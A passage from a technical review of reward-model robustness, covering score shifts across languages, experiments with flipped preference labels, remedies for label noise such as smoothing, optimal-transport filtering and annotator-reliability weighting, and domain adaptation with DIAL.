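The gap between the good and bad answers' scores halves, but their average rises because the bad answer gains more than the good one loses. For these two languages, the index would be (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The gap would also shrink and the average rise if good answers scored higher in the second language and bad answers rose by more, but that would contradict the drop in good answers' scores that Son and colleagues found.

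Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected answers, and on those the two studies agree, so their data do not conflict. Both studies tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The rise in scores for bad answers also appears in MM-Eval's human translations, so machine translation is unlikely to be the only cause. A general upward shift that includes good answers remains unproven.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that scores mainly move towards the middle. The classifiers' scores vary most in English (a standard deviation of 5.9) and about a fifth less in Hindi, Persian and Turkish (4.7). The classifiers also score Hindi answers higher than English ones on average, and the gap is largest where an answer's faults are serious or well hidden. It is 1.30 standardised units in Chat-Hard and 1.13 in Safety, against 0.40 in Chat and 0.19 in Reasoning. A reward model that often fails to detect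 faults in Hindi answers would produce this pattern.

The generative judges' marks in ordinary chat fit less well. They gave rejected answers an average of 3.72 in English and 4.14 in Hindi, so the Hindi average is further from the scale's midpoint of 3. The upward shift may be real, or these judges may default to a 4 when they are unsure. Scoring the preferred answers from the same pairs, which are already translated, would help settle the question.

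In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's marks with those of native speakers and found that GPT-4 tended to mark too generously. It agreed with the majority of three annotators on 97% of judgements in English but only 78% in Japanese, although the Japanese annotators agreed with one another 91% of the time. Son and colleagues cite this study as evidence of higher scores in low-resource languages. Hada, Gumma and colleagues do warn about such languages, but all nine languages they tested have plenty of text. M-RewardBench also lacks low-resource languages, so the study by Zhou and colleagues, which relies on it, doesn't test them either.

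### Does uncertainty explain the higher scores?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models give higher scores when they are less certain. They mainly measure uncertainty by the total surprise of an answer, −Σ ln P(token), where P is the probability that the reward model's base model assigns to each token given the text before it. With results averaged over all four classifiers, languages with more surprising answers had higher scores (correlation 0.81). For individual classifiers the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest could be due to chance.

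This measure may reflect little more than the number of tokens. For URM's base model, the total is 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the average per token is almost the same (34.0 and 33.5). Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the tokenizer, which splits Hebrew into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues prefer the total because, they argue, dividing by the number of tokens hides the extra difficulty. The averages also look wrong, since the base model, Llama 3.1, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and guessing among them at random would give an average surprise of only 11.8.

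Their other measures of uncertainty do not use token probabilities, and they also correlate with higher scores. URM computes five separate quality scores, and its overall score was higher in languages where these disagreed more (a correlation of 0.73). For two generative judges, the researchers sampled five written judgements of each answer and measured how much the judgements differed in meaning, which had correlations of 0.68 and 0.65 with score. These results are better evidence of a link with uncertainty, but they don't show that uncertainty causes the higher scores, because anything else that changes with the amount of text in a language would also correlate with them.

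Two further tests show that total surprise leaves much unexplained. First, adding language as a second predictor of scores, alongside surprise, improved the prediction significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of classifier and category, explaining between 1% and 19% more of the variation. Second, if surprise raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher within each language. For URM, they scored higher in all 23 languages on Safety but lower in all 23 on Chat-Hard.

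### Which uses are affected

A shift in scores between languages affects any use that compares a score with a fixed number or with scores in another language, such as safety filtering. Selecting the highest-scoring answers from a multilingual collection as training data, for example, would favour some languages regardless of quality. The problem also exists outside reward models. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, moderated roughly four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

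Differences in raw scores between languages also distort training when rewards are pooled across languages. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on groups of answers to one question in several languages, and rewards each answer relative to the rest of its group. If Hindi answers get a bonus for being in Hindi, the policy learns to answer in Hindi. A constant bonus would cancel out if all the answers in a group were in one language. The paper's raw reward is an answer's similarity to a reference text, not a reward model's score, but it has the same fault, because equally good answers get different similarities depending on the pair of languages. The paper corrects this by measuring the typical similarity of equivalent texts for each pair.

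Mixing languages can cause problems even for a single user. In a test with the cultural benchmark CARB, Zhang and colleagues left each prompt in its original language and translated the answers into ten languages. Some reward models' scores changed much more than others', and the more accurate models were generally more consistent. They measured the absolute size of the change, so their results do not show which languages received higher scores.

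The simplest correction is to subtract from each score its language's average deviation from the overall mean, which is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language. This reduced the four classifiers' average acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Zhou and colleagues appear to have computed the corrections from the same answers they then tested, so a filter in actual use would probably do somewhat worse. Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in spread, which subtracting a constant cannot remove, and from individual answers that gain or lose more than others in a particular language. Some of it must also be chance, because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of 23 rates, each based on about 100 answers. Separate thresholds also require identifying the language of each text, which cannot always be done reliably.

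Ranking answers within one language needs no such correction. If every Thai score is 1.5 points too high, best-of-n sampling from Thai answers to a Thai prompt still picks the same answer. A smaller gap between the scores of good and bad answers is more serious here, because errors in individual scores can then reverse the order more easily. Pairwise accuracy does detect these reversals.

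## Experiments that flip training labels

In the multilingual experiments, wrong labels were a side effect of translation. To measure the effect of wrong labels alone, researchers swap the winner and loser in some of a preference dataset's training pairs and leave the text unchanged. Nearly all of this text is in English. In this section, "noise" means wrong training labels, except in the few places where wrong test labels also matter.

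### Random flips in four datasets

Shen, Sharma and Qin, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models from four base models. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy on held-out pairs each reward model kept with 30% of the training labels flipped.

| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
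| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

They call the datasets "extremely noise invariant" and write that accuracy is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. But measuring accuracy as a share of its peak makes the loss look small, because guessing already scores 50%. A reward model that falls from 70% to 64.4% keeps 92% of its peak accuracy but loses 28% of its advantage over guessing, which shrinks from 20 points to 14.4. The worst result in the table is for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. If its accuracy peaked at 70%, it ended at 55%, with only a quarter of its advantage left.

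Wrong test labels inflate the share of peak accuracy even more. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a true fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 70% to 65%, and the share kept rises from 89% to 93%. The advantage over guessing falls by 25% either way, so it is the safer measure when the test labels are in doubt.

These reward models withstand flipped labels partly because they gain little from more data. By the formula for random flips, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is worth about as much as a clean one a sixth of its size. Extra data helped most on PKU-SafeRLHF, where doubling the dataset still raised accuracy by only 2.4% to 4.7%. Cutting that dataset to a sixth undoes about 2.6 doublings, which should lower accuracy by roughly 6% to 12%. The actual drop was 6% to 15%.

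The differences between base models fit this explanation less well. The 7B models gained less from extra data than the small ones, so they should also have lost less, but Llama 2 7B lost the most on three of the four datasets. Larger models may be better at memorising individual wrong labels, though the chat version of Llama 2 7B lost much less on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

Flipping labels also improved calibration. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error from 18.3 to 8.6 percentage points. Random flips pull the recorded preferences towards 50%, which pulls the reward model's probabilities the same way. Since the model had been overconfident, this brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. Its confidence did not become a better guide to which pairs it would get wrong. A developer could lower the model's confidence just as well by dividing every score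 by a constant, which would not reduce accuracy.

### Arbitrary labels on a seven-point scale

Annotators of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference, rated how much better one answer was than the other on a scale from −3 to +3. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained reward models to predict this rating. Each model divides the possible gaps between the two answers' scores into seven bands and learns where the boundaries lie.

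They corrupted the training labels in two ways. The first moves each affected label one level up or down. They call this a systematic shift, but the direction is random for each label, so it doesn't imitate an annotator who always exaggerates. It also never reverses a preference, since at most it turns a slight preference into a tie. The second replaces the label with one of the seven levels at random. Three of the seven favour the wrong answer, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of all labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, whose labels they left unchanged.

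| Training labels | Labels reversed | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| All shifted one level | 0% | 95.5% | 69.3% | 85.3% | 88.1% | 84.6% |
| 25% random | 11% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% random | 21% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% random | 32% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
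| 100% random | 43% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

With 25% random labels, the model lost 3.9 points on RewardBench but matched the clean baseline on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (65.5% against 65.4%). The paper's text describes performance at this noise level as matching the baseline, which is true for RM-Bench but not for RewardBench.

The damage varies a lot by category. With half of the labels replaced, the model lost 5% of its advantage over guessing in Safety, 11% in Chat, 40% in Chat-Hard and 61% in Reasoning. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that preferences about safety carry a clearer signal, which seems right. A refusal and a harmful answer are easy to tell apart, so a few correct labels are enough to teach the difference. In many Chat-Hard pairs, however, the rejected answer looks good at first sight.

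The Chat-Hard result is more convincing than the Reasoning result because Chat-Hard accuracy falls at every step. Reasoning accuracy rises again when 75% of the labels are random, and is still 66.8% when all the labels are random and so give the model nothing to learn. It also ranged from 72.6% to 88.1% across four experiments with shifted labels, none of which changed the preferred response in any pair. Something other than the preference labels evidently affects Reasoning accuracy, and the boxed results in RewardBench's maths pairs are an obvious candidate.

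### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips are the easiest label errors to tolerate, because nothing in the text predicts them and they tend to cancel out. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared them with flips that depend on answer length and teach the model to prefer shorter answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on HH-RLHF with each kind of flip and measured its accuracy as an implicit reward model. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, and GAPO is their own method.

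| Method | Kind of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO | By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | Random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr.DPO | By length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

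At a flip rate of 10%, random flips cost DPO 1 point and length-based flips cost it 11.6, which is nearly all of its advantage over guessing. (The slight recovery at 20% suggests that differences of two or three points in this table may be chance.)

Dr.DPO handles random flips well but falls below 50% when flips depend on length. It gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly, assuming they are mislabelled. But length is easy to learn, and once the model has learned to prefer short answers, the pairs it fits badly are the correctly labelled ones in which a long answer wins. Dr.DPO then probably gives less weight to the labels that could correct the model.

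For each batch of pairs, GAPO nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average gap between winners and losers, then gives less weight to the pairs whose gap shrinks the most. It did better than DPO except at 40% length-based flips, where they tied. But its weights are only weakly related to label errors. In a run with 20% random flips, 30% of the labels were wrong in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth.

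Labeling errors do less harm than the same number of random flips when they fall mainly on pairs of responses that are almost equally good, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. To predict the damage, a developer therefore needs to know whether the errors correlate with an easily learned feature, such as length, or only with the difficulty of the choice.

*When Human Preferences Flip* shows that a model can sometimes learn the pattern in flipped labels. In tests where the researchers made flips depend on features such as length, the estimated flip probabilities clearly separated flipped from unflipped pairs. With real data, nobody knows in advance which features matter.

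### How many labels are wrong to begin with?

Deliberate flips are made on top of the errors already in the dataset. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and a researcher flips 30% of the labels at random, some flips correct existing errors, and 40% of the labels end up wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook, puts the error rate of most real annotation between 5% and 20%. Two attempts to measure the rate in HH-RLHF gave higher figures.

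One estimate, by Pan and colleagues, uses Cleanlab, which usually trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. Cleanlab flags an example when the classifier gives the opposite label a probability at least as high as it typically gives to examples that carry that label. It flagged 39% of the 321,600 answers in HH-RLHF. These labels are on single answers, not pairs, so the figure is a poor guide to how many preferences are wrong.

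The other estimate, which uses whole pairs, comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they subtracted the labelled loser's score from the labelled winner's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the labelled loser higher, even though they had been trained on those labels.

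As a check on the method, GPT-4 also labelled the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average gap, 54.4% of pairs with a gap around zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gap. In one pair near zero, a user wants help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running they like and the other asks what kind of programme they want, so either label seems defensible.

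They also sorted the data by average gap, split it into tenths, and trained a separate reward model on each. On the validation set, the models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%, about the same as guessing.

Both estimates count the labels that conflict with the predictions of a model trained on similar labels. They are therefore likely to miss errors that follow a learnable pattern, which are the most damaging kind. If annotators consistently favoured long answers, for example, all ten reward models would learn to favour them too, and their vote would confirm the wrong labels.

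### Correcting or smoothing suspect labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the same vote to repair the data. They take the pairs with a negative average gap, swap their winners and losers and train a new reward model on the result. A milder version keeps the recorded label but smooths it:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × loss for the recorded label + α × loss for the reversed label

With α = 0.1, the loss on a single pair is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 90%, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. A larger gap increases the loss, so training does not push the model toward certainty about a doubtful label. In their main comparison, they smoothed only the suspect pairs. They also added a margin based on each pair's average gap to the loss of every pair, so that clear preferences produce larger score differences.

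The benefit of swapping labels depends on which pairs are swapped. For the 500 lowest validation pairs, swapping would raise agreement with GPT-4 from 16.4% to 83.6%. For pairs near zero, it would lower agreement from 54.4% to 45.6%, so smoothing is the better choice there.

The researchers plotted accuracy on three validation sets during training. On the original labels, the uncorrected reward model did best, peaking after about 4,500 steps and then declining. On pairs labelled by GPT-4, and on those where GPT-4 and the original label agreed, the uncorrected model's accuracy fluctuated, and the models trained on corrected or smoothed labels did better overall. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected model had learned the annotators' mistakes, which raised its accuracy on a validation set with the same mistakes. The result fits that explanation, but it would look the same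 if the annotators had been right and the correction had moved the model towards GPT-4's preferences.

A remedy for label noise can also work without identifying the wrong labels. PLC-DPO, a recent method for training policies on noisy preferences, applies a correction of about 11%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that flipped pairs receive no larger a share of this correction than their share of the data, so PLC-DPO corrects right and wrong labels alike. It still performs about as well as the paper's own method, which concentrates its correction on flipped pairs. Some of the benefit of such methods may come from making the model less certain of every label.

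### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting a share of the loss for the reversed label. This pushes scores back apart, undoing the shrinkage that random flips cause, whereas label smoothing adds that share and pulls scores together.

Another version, called forward correction, adjusts the prediction instead. If the reward model predicts that judges prefer answer A with probability P, and the flip rate is p, then A should win a share p + (1 − 2p)P of the recorded comparisons. Training compares the recorded label with this adjusted probability. For the rice pair at p = 0.3, the predicted 82% becomes 63%. The loss is 0.47 if the label is right and 0.99 if it is wrong, compared with 0.20 and 1.70 without the correction. However high P is, the loss from a contrary label never exceeds −ln 0.3, or 1.20, so training no longer has to distort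 the model's scores to fit a few very unlikely labels.

Pan and colleagues tested forward correction and several other remedies on three datasets with 20% of the training labels flipped. They again used good or bad labels for single answers, so the table shows how much of the variation in the clean test labels each reward model explained, rather than pairwise accuracy.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
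|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| Forward correction | 11.6% | 40.9% | 66.8% |
| NLS, a variant of label smoothing | 19.5% | 44.1% | 70.3% |
| SelectiveRM (optimal transport) | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

Forward correction gained between 1.4 and 2.9 points, the least of the three remedies. It also relies most heavily on the assumption that errors are random and their rate is known.

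Overestimating the flip rate is riskier than underestimating it. If 25% of labels are wrong, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as 70%. But if the developer assumes Cleanlab's figure of 39% for HH-RLHF, the true preference would have to be (0.70 − 0.39) / 0.22, or 141%, to explain that 70%. No probability can be that high, so with the subtracted loss the score gap grows without limit. If 39% of labels are wrong and the developer assumes 25%, the model learns a preference of 68% instead of 90%, which is too cautious but still ranks the two responses correctly.

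### Leaving out labels that disagree with their neighbours

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, does not correct any labels. It tries to leave the wrong ones out, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. (The Wasserstein distance in the bound for new languages comes from the same theory.)

The method first turns every prompt and answer into an embedding that stays fixed throughout. At each training step, the reward model predicts a score for every example, and the method computes the cost of matching the recorded label of example i with the predicted score of example j:

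cost(i, j) = squared distance between the two embeddings + loss of j's score against i's label

A solver then matches labels with predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It can leave some labels unmatched, which removes errors. If Cleanlab estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, the solver matches only the 80% that fit best. A "bad" label on an answer that closely resembles many highly scored answers fits poorly with any nearby prediction, so the solver leaves it out. The reward model trains on the matched labels, its predictions change, and the process repeats at the next step.

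The gains in the table are the largest of any method Pan and colleagues tried. Results also stayed fairly stable as errors increased. When the flip rate rose from 5% to 20%, explained variation fell 6.8 points on HelpSteer and only 1.3 and 1.9 points on the other two datasets. Most of the benefit comes from leaving examples out. On HelpSteer, a version that could discard labels but did not use the embeddings still explained 27.9% of the variation.

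In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues trained only a small network on top of embeddings from an existing reward model. Those embeddings already reflected a good deal of preference training, which should make wrong labels easier to spot. But the method doesn't depend on that one source of embeddings, since it cut the squared error by 24% to 30% on PKU-SafeRLHF with six other base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 families.

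The method mainly assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours more often than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when errors resemble a real pattern. They motivate the method with errors that vary from example to example, but when they vary the error rates in their tests, the chance of a flip depends only on whether the true label is good or bad. It is unclear how well the method would work if flips depended on length. The method also needs an error rate to decide how much data to discard, and with Cleanlab's estimate for SHP it would discard almost half the dataset.

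### Weighting annotators by reliability

When several people label each pair, researchers can use their agreement with one another to estimate how far to trust each annotator. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure from 1979.

The procedure uses its current estimate of each annotator's reliability to compute the probability that the true verdict on each pair is A, B or a tie. It then uses those probabilities to recompute how often each annotator votes for A, B or a tie when each of those is the true verdict. It repeats the two steps until the figures settle.

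Suppose it finds that, leaving ties aside, one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first votes for A and the other two vote for B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)², or 4 to 1, whereas a majority vote would have chosen B.

Huang and colleagues then drop the pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie, and give the others more weight in training if the reliable annotators agree. The first step removes 29% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, and 32% in HelpSteer2. Under simple averaging, 12% of the pairs in each dataset were ties.

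The experiments measured the quality of policies trained directly on the preferences, not reward-model accuracy. An automatic judge compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's. The length-adjusted share of answers it preferred to GPT-4's rose in all twelve comparisons (two base models, two datasets and three training methods), with a median gain of 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain, 11.7 points, came where ordinary training had made the policy worse than it was before training. In a further test with DPO on MultiPref, the full method gained 2.8 points, compared with 0.2 without the reliability estimates and 1.9 without the extra weights.

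The method needs annotators who label enough pairs, and a record of who labelled what. Some annotators in MultiPref received very low reliability scores mainly because they had labelled so few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated judgements in the same position in each pair's list as if they came from the same person. The policies still improved, which suggests that some of the gain on that dataset comes from identifying contested pairs rather than reliable annotators.

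### Disagreement that is not an error

These remedies assume that each pair has a right answer and that a label that departs from it is a mistake, but some disagreement is a real difference of opinion. Huang and colleagues mention "genuine divergence regarding ambiguous prompts" and say that their inferred preference is a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. Yet they also list cultural background, along with ability and attention, among the reasons annotators differ in reliability.

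Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers, 30% prefer short ones, and all of them label carefully. A reward model trained in the ordinary way learns that the detailed answer wins 70% of the time, a score gap of 0.85, which is a fair description of the group. The remedies for label noise would all tend to erase the minority's preference. A vote among reward models would swap the minority's labels, optimal transport would flag them as inconsistent with their neighbours, and the reliability procedure would rate 30% of the annotators as unreliable. A flip-rate correction with p = 0.3 would turn the 70% into 100%. Each of these changes would look like an improvement on tests labelled by the majority.

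Asking annotators to label the same pairs twice would help separate careless errors from opinions, because careless errors should change between rounds while opinions mostly should not. It would not separate an opinion from a consistent bias, such as preferring long answers regardless of content. Whether to correct such a bias depends on what the developer wants the reward model to measure.

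## From clean training data to messy text, disputed labels and new domains

A flipped label changes which answer is marked as better, while slang and misspellings change only the text. Wu and Choudhury tested this kind of text noise and a change of language using the same base model and the same three Reddit forums, so their results show which of the two harms a reward model more. They also tested DIAL, a remedy that needs unlabeled text from the target.

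### How DIAL adapts a reward model

In DIAL, the base model turns a prompt and answer into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, and two small networks read that embedding. The reward head computes the score as usual. The critic learns to tell source text from target text. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The critic assigns a number to every text and adjusts itself so that source texts average as far above target texts as possible. A penalty limits how steeply its output can change between nearby embeddings. With that limit, the difference between the two averages estimates the Wasserstein distance from the bound for new domains.
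2. The base model adjusts its embeddings to shrink this difference, while the critic stays fixed.
3. The base model and the reward head train on labelled source pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose the critic gives English posts an average of 1.2 and Korean posts an average of 0.4. The base model then moves the two sets of embeddings towards each other, while the ordinary loss keeps good and bad English answers apart. Ideally, good Korean answers end up near good English ones and get similar scores. This happened in the researchers' plots of legal advice in Korean, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because no labels identify which Korean answers are good.

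### Messy text and new languages side by side

In the test on messy text, the target is the original Reddit posts, and the source is formal rewrites of them by Gemma 2 9B, which corrected the spelling and grammar and expanded abbreviations. In the language test, the originals are the source and their translations are the target. The table shows average accuracy on the target.

| Training | Formal to original English | English to Korean, Thai and Chinese |
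|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Source labels, plus next-word prediction on target text | 64.7% | 61.7% |
| DIAL | 70.3% | 66.1% |
| Target labels only | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Source and target labels | 73.3% | 67.9% |

Without adaptation, the reward model scores 5.7 points below one trained on target labels when the text is messier, and 3.9 points below when the language changes. But models trained on the translations were less accurate than those trained on the messy text. As a share of the target-trained model's advantage over guessing, the loss is almost the same, at 25% for messy text and 24% for a new language.

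DIAL recovers more than half of the accuracy lost on messy text and all of the accuracy lost on the translations. Next-word prediction on the same kind of text did not help, so reading target text is not enough to explain the recovery. Each test has only 1,000 pairs, so the choice of pairs adds about 1.5 points of uncertainty to each accuracy. A 2-point gain on one forum could easily be due to chance, and DIAL's gain on science questions may be too. The averages are more reliable, although the nine language tests contain only 3,000 different pairs, each in three translations.

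Unfamiliar slang may explain only part of the drop in accuracy on messy text. People on Reddit vote for jokes and a friendly tone as well as for information, and a formal rewrite can remove what made an answer win. The unchanged label is then wrong for the rewritten text. Testing the formally trained model on formal posts would show how much of the drop comes from this, but Wu and Choudhury report only its accuracy on the original posts.

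Formality may not fully explain these results. Wu and Choudhury write that DIAL gained least on the forum for simple explanations because the rewritten posts there were still fairly informal. But DIAL gained 3 points on that forum and only 2 on science questions. If the rewritten explanations had stayed close to the originals, training on them should also have caused only a small loss, yet the loss was 7 points, the largest of the three forums.

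### When matching the two domains goes wrong

Wu and Choudhury admit that DIAL can align the embeddings through a shortcut. In their toy task, a model must pick the one item out of five that belongs to a different food category, but it could learn "not fruit" instead of "the odd one out". Without DIAL, reward models trained on one category and tested on another got 32% right on average, where guessing would give 20%. DIAL improved accuracy in all 20 combinations of categories, but only to 56% on average.

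The Reddit experiments are also easier for DIAL than actual use would be. The unlabelled target text appears to be the same posts in another form, so it differs from the source in style or language but hardly in topic. The target answers also come from preference pairs, so half of them are the preferred ones, as in the source. If most of the available Korean answers were poor, making the Korean and English embeddings overlap would place some poor Korean answers among the good English ones.

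DIAL also helped much less when the task changed. Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on rated fragments of student essays, each about 10 to 100 words long, and tested them on whole essays. The correlation with human marks was 0.52 without adaptation, 0.58 with DIAL and 0.86 with labels for whole essays.

### Clean training labels, disputed test labels

The next kind of noise affects only the test data. A developer may train on carefully checked pairs and then find that people disagree about how to label the test pairs.

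In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), three annotators judged 60 comparisons of answers about engineering and 60 about cooking, and agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. If they err independently and equally often, each is wrong on 13% to 19% of the pairs, and a perfect reward model would match one annotator's labels 81% to 87% of the time. If their errors cluster on pairs that are hard to judge, that match rate could be as low as the agreement rate.

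Agreement can be much higher when someone has made the losing answers bad on purpose. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, asked a student to check samples from seven of their datasets. The student agreed with 140 of 141 labels on the six datasets that a language model had written wholly or in part, but with only 14 of 23 on the seventh, which came from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum.

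The ceiling formula does not apply to that 61%, because the labels come from votes and the student is a different kind of judge. The figure could mean that the student was always right and 61% of the labels are correct, or that every label is correct and the student was right 61% of the time, in which case the labels set no ceiling. With 23 pairs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 40% and 80%. Clymer and colleagues attribute the low figure to the difficulty of guessing which comment got more votes.

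Disputed test labels make the drop in a model's accuracy look smaller when the text changes. If 19% of the labels are wrong and the errors are unrelated to the model's, a true drop of 8 points is measured as 5. The model's measured advantage over random guessing still shrinks by the same percentage as its true advantage.

Reporting results by level of annotator agreement would be more informative still. If three annotators each err independently 19% of the time, they agree on about 54% of pairs, and 99% of those unanimous verdicts are right. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 81% of the time. Label errors would therefore be unlikely to explain a loss of accuracy on the unanimous pairs.

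These calculations all assume that errors are independent. If a reward model trained on target labels shares the annotators' biases and one trained elsewhere does not, part of the apparent failure to transfer may reflect a difference in preferences.

### Changing words at random

Formal rewriting gives only two levels of messiness, but LeVine and colleagues varied the amount by changing each word of a prompt or summary with a set probability. They deleted the word, replaced it with a random English word or inserted a random one, and repeated the test with ten sets of random changes. At a probability of 25%, one example reads "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not", where the original asked whether the relationship could be fixed.

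Accuracy fell as the share of changed words rose, and it fell faster when the changes were to the answers than to the prompt. With few changes to the answers, the model was overconfident, as it was after translation. With many changes, its confidence collapsed too, and its calibration became better than on the original text. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a reward model can handle a text, because a model that can't tell which answer is better is still well calibrated if it gives both about the same score.

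The researchers do not claim that random words resemble any real change in text. A misspelt word usually still tells the reader what the writer meant, while a random word such as "trombidiid" destroys information. They also doubt that the preference labels still hold when many words are changed. If the changes fall on the one sentence that made a summary better, the test label is wrong, and the experiment is testing label noise instead of messy text.

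They also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, with

energy = −ln(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

which is high when both answers score low. Given one English pair and one fully translated pair, the translated pair had the higher energy 77% of the time. With only the prompt translated, the figure was 63%. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, but it assumes that unfamiliar text gets low scores. For a classifier that gives higher scores to languages with less text, as Zhou and colleagues often found, this check would take the unfamiliar language for the familiar one.

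### A new dataset or topic

A reward model may also have to score clean English text from a source other than its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 classifiers on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same general aim. Three of the datasets are about helpfulness and three are about harmlessness.

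Reward models tested on a helpfulness dataset they were not trained on scored 8.4 points lower on average than models trained on that dataset. The gap was largest when models were trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and tested on HelpSteer3-Preference, where Qwen scored 65.4% instead of 79.2%. Preferred answers average 56 tokens in the HH-RLHF data and 389 in HelpSteer3-Preference. The labels also differ in how they were made. HH-RLHF records a choice between two answers, HelpSteer3-Preference combines graded judgements from several people, and UltraFeedback, the third dataset, uses labels from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences. Some of the 8.4-point gap must reflect different standards for what makes an answer better.

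For harmlessness, the average loss was only 2.0 points, but that average combines large losses and large gains. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF lost 8 to 10 points on the other two datasets. Models trained on either of those two scored 3 to 7 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF's test than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Le and colleagues do not explain this result.

Answer length may help some of these models transfer. The preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of the helpfulness pairs, but in only 34% to 43% of the harmlessness pairs. A learned preference for long answers would therefore help a model on another helpfulness dataset but hurt it on a safety test. Le and colleagues did not test models trained on one category against the other.

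The type of reward model also matters. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained classifiers and implicit reward models on the same datasets. The two were about equal on familiar data, where the classifier won 52% of the comparisons, but the classifier won more than 90% on other datasets. The implicit models also did worse than the classifiers when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the answers changed, to ones written by a different language model. Razin and colleagues had found that translation instead narrowed the classifier's lead, so a result for one kind of unfamiliar text may not hold for another.

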